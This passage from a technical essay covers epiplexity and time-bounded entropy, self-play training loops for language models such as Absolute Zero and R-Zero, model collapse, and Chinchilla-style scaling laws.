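One weakness is that the length of a predictor doesn't count. If V contains all fast programs, it contains one with the enemy's private key written into it, and that program can read every message. Finzi and colleagues similarly object that V limits the time a predictor takes to answer but not the time needed to find the predictor.

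### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues make the program pay for its length. Let X be the data, usually a whole dataset from some random source. Consider every program P that can compute the probability of any possible dataset, and generate samples, within T steps. The best one is

P* = arg min { |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] }

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E[log 1/P(X)] is the average length of the data when encoded with its probabilities. This is a two-part code, with the model first and then whatever the model couldn't predict. Each part has a name:

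- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best model.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)], is the length of the rest.

A rule of grammar that takes 1,000 bits to write down belongs in P* if it shortens the encoded data by more than 1,000 bits and the program can apply it within the time limit. More rules meet this condition in a larger dataset, so epiplexity typically grows with the amount of data. For a million coin flips, no rule saves more bits than it takes to write down, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits. For a million alternating zeros and ones, both are small.

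In this code, the enemy's private key takes up a few thousand bits, so it's worth including only if there are enough messages to decrypt. The formal definition still doesn't count the work of finding the key, because T limits only how long P runs. The measurements described below include training time.

Just adding a time limit to sophistication would not have worked, because a short interpreter that stops after a set time could then serve as the "regularities" of every string, and everything else would count as data.

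### Randomness from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator is a program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. No fast program can tell this string apart from coin flips with more than a tiny advantage ε. Ciphers can serve as generators. The software library Jax, for example, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

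If they do exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < H(G(seed)) ≤ n + c and S(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε.

With a 256-bit seed, a million-bit output and an ε of one in a billion, the output has more than 999,997 bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. (Strictly, the theorem is about how these quantities grow as seeds get longer.) A deterministic program has turned 256 random bits into a million bits that look random and contain almost nothing to learn.

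The proof turns any good predictor into a test for randomness. Suppose a fast model P compresses the generator's output, and let a string pass test t if P encodes it in at most n − t bits. At most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, so a string of coin flips passes with probability at most 2^−t. The test is fast because P is, so the generator's output passes with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Summing these bounds over t from 1 to n shows that P saves at most 1 + nε bits on average. A program that treats all strings as equally likely already achieves a total of n + c bits, so a model more than slightly longer than that program would have a higher total.

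The Kolmogorov complexity of the same output is no more than 256 bits plus the length of G. Its Levin complexity is only slightly higher, because G is fast. Both measures are based on the short program that contains the right seed, and an observer without the seed might need 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find that program.

A weaker version of the non-increase law still holds when the observer's computing time is limited. Suppose a reversible function turns x into y, and a short, fast program turns y back into x. An observer can then undo the function and use the model for x, so the two-part code for y is longer than the one for x by at most the length of the undoing program, plus a constant. A closed system can therefore create much information of either kind only by using computations that are hard to undo. Finzi and colleagues recommend such computations for making synthetic training data.

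### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to find out which computations create something learnable. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a rule is a list of eight bits, one for each pattern, and there are 256 rules. A rule's number is its list read in binary.

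The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. They estimated both quantities for a dataset of 100 million tokens. The columns in the middle give the new value of a cell for each pattern of left neighbour, cell and right neighbour:

| Rule | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
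|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | low | low |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | medium | high |

Rule 30 differs from rules 15 and 54 in two bits each. The programs that generated the data were otherwise identical and did the same amount of computing.

Each step of rule 15 shifts the row one place to the right and flips every bit. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, so the networks only had to copy each cell from 48 places to the left, which they learned to do quickly.

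Under rule 30, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the result, so a small difference at the start spreads along the row. The networks made no progress on this rule. Rule 54 produces small patterns called gliders, which travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network can learn to recognize gliders and predict roughly where they will end up, and the networks kept improving with longer training.

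These results are about transformers, and other observers with as much computing power might do much better. Simulating the row directly takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 table lookups. The largest network in the experiment had nine layers and roughly 28 million weights. At two operations per weight for each cell, it needs about 3.6 billion operations to predict one row. A short program that applies rule 30 would predict the row perfectly with far less computation, so under the formal definition this data should have almost no entropy at that time limit. The networks probably failed because nine layers are too few to carry out 48 consecutive steps. When Finzi and colleagues tested only four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, networks with three layers learned to predict the result perfectly.

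### Models longer than the program that made the data

In a further experiment with rule 54, the networks had to predict 64 steps. Some predicted the last row directly. Others first wrote out every fourth row, which takes more time and bits but makes each prediction easier. With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shorter two-part code, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned the rule itself and no longer needed a catalogue of gliders and collisions.

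They call a process emergent, roughly, if a fast and a slow observer need models of about the same length to predict one step, but the slow observer needs a longer model to predict many steps, and the difference in length grows with the size of the system. They suspect that Conway's Game of Life meets this definition but haven't proved it.

Chess fits the same pattern. A short program could search the game completely but would need far too much time, while AlphaZero's network is much longer and much faster. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the information in the network's weights came from the computation. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, adds that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's source code. For chess, the code would help only a learner with enough time to run it.

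A model may also need skills that the generating program never used. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name, a model has to work it out from the clues, whereas the author could choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards. Finzi and colleagues built two simple versions of this:

- They ran rule 30 for four steps and hid up to five of the starting cells. The program that makes this data only has to delete some cells. The networks reached the best possible predictions, but the computing they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if they were trying all the possibilities. Epiplexity grew as well.
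- They generated sequences of 512 symbols from a random table that gives the chance of each of eight symbols following another, then hid part of the table. The networks learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher than when the whole table was visible or the whole table was hidden.

These experiments bear directly on the length ceiling. An equivalent of the non-increase law for observers with limited time would be that if a program G makes the data, then

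S(data) ≤ |G| + a constant,

at least for an observer with somewhat more time than G took. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that no such limit holds. If they're right, the best model of a short program's output can be longer than that program by any amount, and a learner inside a closed system can keep acquiring structure. But this is a conjecture, supported by small experiments.

### The order of chess data

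In Shannon's theory, the total information in X and Y is the same whichever is learned first, but the order matters when computing time is limited. For example, someone who reads two large primes can predict their product, but someone who reads the product first can't predict the primes, although the product determines them. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-way functions that permute the n-bit strings. As n grows, the difference in total time-bounded entropy between the two orders eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

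They then measured structure as well as randomness, using chess games from Lichess. One set of models, with up to 160 million weights, read the moves of each game followed by the final position, and another set read the final position first. The first order is easy because playing through the moves gives the final position. In the second, the model has to guess which moves led to that position. The second order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, though the difference disappeared when the models had little computing power.

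After extra training on 50,000 examples, the models that had read the position first were much better at judging who was ahead but no better at solving chess puzzles. So they had learned more, but it helped with only one of the two tasks.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. They estimate a trained network's description length from its training, because a description that stored the weights directly would be far too long.

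Prequential coding uses the loss curve. Before each batch of data, the network's loss is the number of bits it would need to encode that batch. The estimate is the sum of

(loss at the time) − (loss of the final network)

over all the training data, or the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network trains on four batches of 1,000 words, with losses of 9, 7, 6.2 and 6 bits per word, and its final loss is 6. The estimate is (3 + 1 + 0.2 + 0) × 1,000 = 4,200 bits. With coin flips the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. With simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small.

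The method isn't rigorous, for two reasons. The losses give upper bounds on the complexity of the data together with the network and on the complexity of the data given the network, but the difference between these bounds need not be an upper bound on the difference between the complexities. The argument also relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity that fails under a time limit, so even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take far too long to run.

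Requential coding produces an actual description of the network. A teacher network trains on the real data, while a sender and a receiver hold identical copies of a student network. At each step the teacher writes some text, the sender transmits it, and both copies of the student train on it. Let D be the average number of extra bits that the student's code needs for the teacher's text, compared with the teacher's own code. A trick with shared random numbers lets the sender transmit the text in about

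D + log(1 + D) + 4

bits. If D is 1,000, that comes to 1,014 bits, however long the text is. The receiver ends up with the finished student, so the sum over all steps is the length of a real description, and decoding it takes as long as training the student.

In tests by Finzi and colleagues, the prequential estimate was usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two mostly ranked datasets in the same order. They found requential coding 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding. *Requential Coding* (2026) estimates that evaluating the code length takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, or a third extra if saved copies of the teacher already exist.

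Even the rigorous method bounds only the total length of the two-part code. A better, untried program might divide the total differently between structure and noise. The result also depends on the type of network, the training algorithm and the settings. Finzi and colleagues expect these errors to be too small to reverse a clear ranking. But for rule 30, a different kind of program would have changed the result completely.

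### How much structure text contains

Finzi and colleagues compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact shade of each pixel. They suggest that the difference in epiplexity is why training on text helps with so many other tasks and training on images doesn't.

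They also derived a formula from published scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss falls as its size and training data grow. For a dataset of D tokens and unlimited computing, the prequential estimate approaches

β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β),

where β and D₀ depend on the type of data. With their constants for language, a trillion tokens of text come to about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 11 gigabytes. A trillion tokens of 32 × 32 images come to about a eighteenth of that.

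The proven result is much weaker. If one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least in proportion to log n. For a trillion bits of data, log n is about 40. The proof works by counting programs and doesn't identify any particular source. So the 11 gigabytes are an estimate of what networks absorb from text, and nobody has ruled out a far shorter program that predicts text as well in the same time.

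### Performance on new tasks

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, not how useful that structure is, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee success at any given task. But they found that ADO, an existing method for choosing training data, selected data with higher epiplexity and produced better language models, even though it wasn't designed to increase epiplexity.

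Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks, which they called "largely untested". Two of the researchers had also worked on the original paper. They trained a separate model with 124 million weights on each of five kinds of text, including web pages, computer code and medical papers, then gave all five models the same seven tests without further training. The correlation between epiplexity and average score was 0.88. With only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in twenty. For comparison, the correlation between the overall magnitude of a model's weights and its average score was 0.01.

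They also built a method, EpiSelect, that estimates during training which kind of text would add the most epiplexity and then uses more of it. The table gives average accuracy on ten tests:

| Model size | Text in its natural proportions | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The advantage over ADO is within the variation between training runs for the smaller model and is half a percentage point for the larger one. These figures come from a newer collection of text because Su and colleagues found a flaw in the Pile, which such studies had generally used. Training only on the Pile's largest part, ordinary web pages, beat ADO, so the Pile could hardly show which selection method was better.

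Finally, they trained one model to write training text for another, using the increase in the learner's epiplexity as the writer's reward, with no external check on the text. The learner scored higher on a standard set of language tests after training on this text than after training on text the writer produced before it had received any rewards.

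## Language models that train on their own problems

The rules of chess determine who won, so AlphaZero didn't need anyone to judge its games. Most tasks people want language models to do have no such rules. For example, nobody can write a short program that decides whether an essay is good. Since 2025, researchers have tested how far self-play can go beyond board games by having models write their own training problems, mostly in areas where a verifier, a procedure that checks answers, can take the place of the rules.

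### Absolute Zero

Computer code is a convenient place to start, since anyone can find out what a program does by running it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a loop in which one language model both sets Python puzzles and solves them. Each puzzle has three parts: a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. The loop works like this:

1. Propose. The model looks at a few earlier puzzles and writes a new program with an input.
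2. Validate. Python runs the program. The loop discards it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden software package or gives a different output the second time.
3. Solve. The model sees part of the puzzle and has to supply the rest. It predicts the output, finds an input that gives the stated output, or writes a program that fits several examples. In the last case it sees only half the examples, along with a short description.
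4. Check. Python runs the answer. Any input that gives the right output counts, and a program must also fit the hidden examples.
5. Learn. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make rewarded puzzles and answers more likely.

The model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer. For setting a puzzle, it receives 1 − s, where s is the share of its own attempts that succeed, but nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the reward for setting the puzzle is 0.75. The reward is highest for puzzles the model can only just solve, and these get harder as the model improves. AlphaZero's opponent likewise gets stronger as AlphaZero improves.

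The model can set puzzles it can't solve, because running a program forwards may be easy when working back from the output is hard.

The only puzzle the researchers supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the trained models on coding and mathematics problems written by people:

| Model | Human-selected training problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
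| Qwen2.5-7B | before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | before training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The coder model had the best average, even though it had practised only on its own puzzles. Models trained on human mathematics problems still had the best mathematics scores. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition with 30 problems, the coder model went from two correct answers to six.

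Most of the gain came from learning to solve puzzles rather than learning to set better ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.4, a gain four-fifths as large as with full training. Model size mattered more. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, although the two larger ones started level. On tests that resembled the training puzzles, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 training steps, while the others continued to improve.

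### Voting on the answers

Python can't check the answer to a word problem. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a vote instead. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. According to *SPADE* (2026), R-Zero's developers reported that it stopped improving after a few rounds.

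Longer runs had worse results. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes a run of 15 rounds in which accuracy peaked at round 4 and then declined. The usual warning signs, such as falling diversity in the model's output, did not predict the decline. A measure of how much learnable information each round added was a better predictor, reaching zero at round 3, one round before the peak.

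Much of the trouble lies in the questions. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether they made sense. The share that did fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero tries to avoid questions that are too easy or too hard by keeping only those on which 30% to 80% of the Solver's answers agree. But a question with no right answer also tends to get divided answers, so the filter raised the proportion of nonsense. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on repaired versions of the questions averaged 49.91 on seven mathematics tests, while one trained on the originals averaged 46.54.

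Other loops have had similar trouble. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports that its agent, Marvo, did not improve on any of four tests after round 6, while the accuracy of its training questions fell from 68.5% to 43.6%. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to search for information, found little or no improvement after the second round. By contrast, *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about images was still improving at round 5, though R-Zero's decline had only just begun by then.

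A plateau can also mean that a loop has exhausted its training data. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about satellite images without labels. Test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds, but by only half a point in the last. Accuracy kept rising when the researchers repeatedly doubled the number of training queries. Because the loop was taking in new data, this result provides little evidence about closed systems.

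A verifier needs to check the puzzles as well as the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested loops like Absolute Zero's with and without the gate that decides which puzzles enter the training set. Without the gate, the loop collapsed and didn't recover, whatever the reward. When the reward was for agreement, corrupted puzzles eventually received higher rewards than sound ones, because the solver had settled on the same wrong answers.

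AlphaZero's result carries over best to tasks where a program can check both the question and the answer. When the model has to judge its own questions and answers, most published training loops stall within a few rounds, and nobody has yet shown one that keeps improving for long.

### Formal mathematics

Mathematics is most like a board game when it is written in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's checker is a program whose rules are fixed, like those of chess. Barring bugs, it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier theorems, however persuasive the proof may seem.

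*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's adaptation of AlphaZero to Lean. A position is a list of statements still to be proved, and a move is a proof step. A neural network suggests steps, a search tries them, and the network learns from the proofs that Lean accepts.

A theorem prover needs a supply of statements to prove, whereas a Go program can start every game from an empty board. DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million human-written problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations changed the problem's meaning. This did less harm than one might expect, because a mistranslated statement can still be true or false, and Lean can still check a proof of it.

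At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they reached silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, and contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each (Google DeepMind, 2024). While working on a problem, AlphaProof wrote variations of it and trained on them. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers found that AlphaProof had limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

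Later provers rely more on language models. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) uses a large model to divide a theorem into smaller claims and a smaller model to prove each one. The system joins the pieces into complete proofs to train on, then improves by reinforcement learning, with a reward for proofs that Lean accepts. It solved 49 of the 658 problems then in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam, a hard North American university competition. The leaderboard data in *Numina Fuse* (2026) show five provers with reported solutions to all 672 problems in the current version by the end of September 2026, though not all under the same conditions.

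One of them is Forall, an agent described in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026). Agents of this type have a general-purpose language model write a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. Their success is good evidence that a checker is useful, but weaker evidence for self-training, because the underlying models learned from huge amounts of human text, quite possibly including solutions to old Putnam problems.

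Minimo, a 2024 system by Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, is closer to AlphaZero's conditions. It starts from axioms, invents conjectures and tries to prove them, but it works only in small areas such as elementary arithmetic and logic. Lean can reject a false proof but can't determine which theorems are worth proving, so a loop that invents its own theorems could keep proving true but useless ones forever.

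### Does training add ability?

A language model writes its answers partly at random, so it may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 90%, but the model stops using the unusual approach that worked on B, so its success rate on B falls to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solves both almost every time, while the trained one solves only A.

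*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in real models. The researchers compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made existing abilities easier to sample and hadn't added new ones.

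A correct answer can be a lucky guess, though. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picks numbers at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, the trained models were ahead at every k. A weakness of the measure is that another language model has to grade the reasoning.

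Researchers also disagree about which tasks to test. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current training mostly preserves the set of problems a model can solve, but mentions research by Liu and colleagues in which that set grew a great deal. Liu and colleagues argue that the pessimistic results come from areas such as competition mathematics, where base models had already had a lot of practice.

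If every attempt at a problem fails, a model learns nothing from it in ordinary training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a sequence of easier problems can get around this. It proposes a fair test, which is whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model fails when both get the same large number of attempts.

AlphaZero would have passed that test. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random network picks a particular strong move about one time in 30, so it would play 40 such moves in a row about once in 10⁵⁹ games. No pass@k experiment could have detected that skill in the untrained network. AlphaZero acquired it in small steps, each within reach of its search. The pass@k results don't rule out the same for language models, but a loop needs intermediate problems and a way to check when it has solved them.

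The dispute matters less if capability includes a time limit. Suppose a base model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts and training raises that to once in two. In Levin's terms, the solution's complexity falls from about 10 bits to 1, and a user gets it about 500 times as fast. That's a real improvement even though the base model could already find the solution. But such improvements would stop once everything the base model can find has become easy to sample.

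### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write text to replace them, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Keeping a tenth of the original articles in every generation reduced the damage considerably.

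In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added the new text to it. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error if the data accumulate. In their experiments, language models also did not collapse when data accumulated.

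In January 2026 Hector Zenil turned collapse into an argument against self-improvement, in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*. Let P be the true distribution of the data and Qₜ the model's distribution after t rounds. Each round mixes the two:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Zenil argued that a model inevitably degenerates if αₜ, the share of outside signal, tends to zero, as it would when the model increasingly trains on its own output.

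The revised paper, now called *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, concedes that this was too strong. The original error shrinks by a factor of 1 − αₜ in every round, so the outcome depends on how much outside signal accumulates over all the rounds. Suppose the outside signal's share, αₜ, is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The share tends to zero, but so does the error, with only 1% of it left after 99 rounds. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

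Two claims remain after the revision. The first is that a model trained to imitate itself perfectly does not change, because its best imitation is itself. The second is that models gradually lose variety if each generation learns only from a finite sample of the previous generation's outputs. The paper measures variety by the chance that two random outputs differ. Each generation of N samples multiplies this chance by 1 − 1/N on average, so after 1,000 generations of 1,000 samples each, it falls to about 37% of its original value.

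This argument doesn't depend on description length. The equations contain the model's probabilities, the number of samples and the share of outside signal, and they would be the same for a program of a thousand bits or a trillion. The paper accepts the non-increase law but says that the law can't determine which method will find something useful in a finite time. It concludes that copying itself gives a model no direction in which to improve, however much room for complexity it has, so its conclusion is quite different from the length ceiling.

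### Is a verifier outside the system?

Zenil and his co-authors count chess rules, proof checkers and measurements of running code as independent correction, even if the model writes all its own training examples. By their standard, AlphaZero, Absolute Zero and AlphaProof aren't closed loops, so the collapse argument doesn't apply to them, though it more or less applies to a loop in which the model votes on its own answers.

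The same loops can be closed under the non-increase law. Python and Lean are finite programs, so they can run on the same computer as the model, with no network connection and nothing entering from outside. A verifier can therefore be independent of the model's opinions without adding any new bits of Kolmogorov complexity. The model could work out all of Lean's verdicts given enough time, but when its time is limited, each verdict can still provide new information of the kind that Xu and colleagues' measure was designed to count.

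The revised paper's own experiment blurs this distinction. It hid one of 11,250 simple rules for generating a string of bits, showed a program the first eight bits, and let it collect evidence for 14 rounds. The researchers repeated this for 48 rules:

| New evidence in each round | Accuracy on later bits | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true bit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
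| The true bit at the most uncertain position | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases the program's hypothesis agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so agreement was useless as a sign of progress. Agreement among R-Zero's voters has the same problem. But the "verifier" in this experiment supplies true data. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes about 13.5 bits, and the program may receive up to 14, so it does better, as expected. Lean never supplies data of this kind, and Absolute Zero is better evidence that a checker can help without it.

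A harder objection in the paper is that the verifier stays the same while the model improves. Chess has one fixed standard of success, but general self-improvement would mean taking on new tasks, and someone or something must decide what counts as success at each one. If the model decides alone, it is grading itself again. Lean postpones the problem because it can check proofs in almost any branch of mathematics, but it can't check a new theory in biology. That takes an experiment, which brings in new bits.

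### What the pretrained model already knew

The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the problems used in the loop. Qwen2.5 had already been trained on trillions of words and word fragments, including a great deal of code and mathematics, so it could write Python and follow English prompts before the first round. The researchers also chose the three types of puzzle and supplied the rewards.

The gain depended heavily on the pretrained model. The same loop added 10.2 points to the score of the 7-billion-weight Qwen coder but only 3.2 to that of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Training Llama on human-selected problems did little better, adding 4.5 points.

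The bound on AlphaZero's weights applies here too, with the complexity of the pretrained weights added. Even if the software, which now includes Python, took up a gigabyte, the loop could add at most about 8 billion bits to that complexity, while the 7 billion weights occupy some 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. The coder model's mathematics score nevertheless rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Like AlphaZero, Absolute Zero improved by working out consequences of what it started with, but it started with a large part of what people have written rather than the rules of a game.

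*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) starts two networks from random weights, so they inherit nothing from earlier training. A generator writes programs for a universal Turing machine, and a learner tries to predict their output. The generator earns reward for sequences at the edge of what the learner can predict. Neither network trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of several natural datasets improved steadily as the researchers increased the computing power. They call the result a proof of concept. The learner can't have picked up particular facts about the world this way, so it must have learned patterns that the output of programs shares with natural data.

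## Parameter count and the capability of language models

People usually give a language model's size as its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. The coder model in Absolute Zero has 7 billion. Parameter count is the everyday counterpart of description length, and most people who argue that a more capable model has to be bigger mean that it needs more parameters.

### From parameters to bits

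Stored size depends on how precisely a developer records each parameter. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 8 would shrink the coder model from 112 billion bits to 56 billion. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a series of controlled experiments on memorization, found that rounding parameters to 8 bits did not reduce the number of facts a model could hold, so half of the 112 billion bits are unnecessary for storing facts.

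Some of the remaining bits are redundant. If you swap two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the file changes but every output stays the same.

A short program can regenerate AlphaZero's weights, so the program's length is a much tighter upper bound on their description length than their stored size is. This method doesn't give a tighter bound for a language model, because the program would have to include the training text. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). With good compression, that text would take up about 3 bits per token, or 45 trillion bits. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up 128 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter, so its stored size is a much tighter upper bound.

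Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A model with 600 billion parameters might use 37 billion per token. It needs memory for all 600 billion, but does about as much computation per token as an ordinary "dense" model with 37 billion.

### The scaling law

If developers keep the data and the training method the same, size predicts performance well. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which people call the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

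L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average code length per token, measured with natural logarithms. E is the part of the loss that more parameters or data cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to C4, a collection of web pages, and its coefficients come to E = 1.869, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.3527. Training takes about 6ND operations. DeepMind's model Gopher had a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, which allows ND to be 9.6 × 10²². For 70 billion parameters, that leaves 1.37 trillion tokens. N^α is then about 6,680, so the size term is 521/6,680, or 0.078. The data term is also 0.078, and the loss is 1.869 + 0.078 + 0.078 = 2.025. The same budget can pay for other combinations:

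| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher's size) | 343 billion | 0.048 | 0.127 | 2.044 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 0.078 | 0.078 | 2.025 |
| 8 billion | 12 trillion | 0.168 | 0.036 | 2.073 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

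Until then, developers had followed a 2020 scaling law by training very large models on comparatively little text. GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter and Google's PaLM about 1.4, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier law's error to its data, which came from the early stages of training runs rather than from finished ones. The new rule was about 20 tokens per parameter for any amount of computation. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the ratio stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the change reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM.

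The coefficients are less certain than their decimal places suggest. For Gopher's budget, the Chinchilla paper's formula gave a best size of 40 billion parameters on a different collection of text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published formula was inconsistent with the original paper's two other methods of finding the best size.

Since 2022 many developers have chosen to train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimizes the loss for a given amount of training computation, but it ignores the computation needed to run the model afterwards. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table has a slightly higher loss than the 70-billion-parameter model but needs only about a ninth as much computation per token, so it uses less overall if enough people use it. Llama 3's smallest version was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The loss in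 the last row is probably too low, since *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models keep learning in extremely long training runs, but more slowly than the formula predicts. Text for runs this long is also running short, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) accounts for repeated text by treating the number of different tokens separately from the number of tokens processed.

The formula also predicts that, with training data fixed at 1.37 trillion tokens, lengthening a model from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters reduces the loss from 2.123 to 2.025. An infinitely large model would still have a loss of 1.947, because adding parameters doesn't shrink the data term. The premise that greater capability requires greater length is therefore a fair rule of thumb within a family of models trained in the same way on the same text. It fails for Gopher and Chinchilla, which differ mainly in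 how their developers divided training compute between parameters and data.

### Capability density

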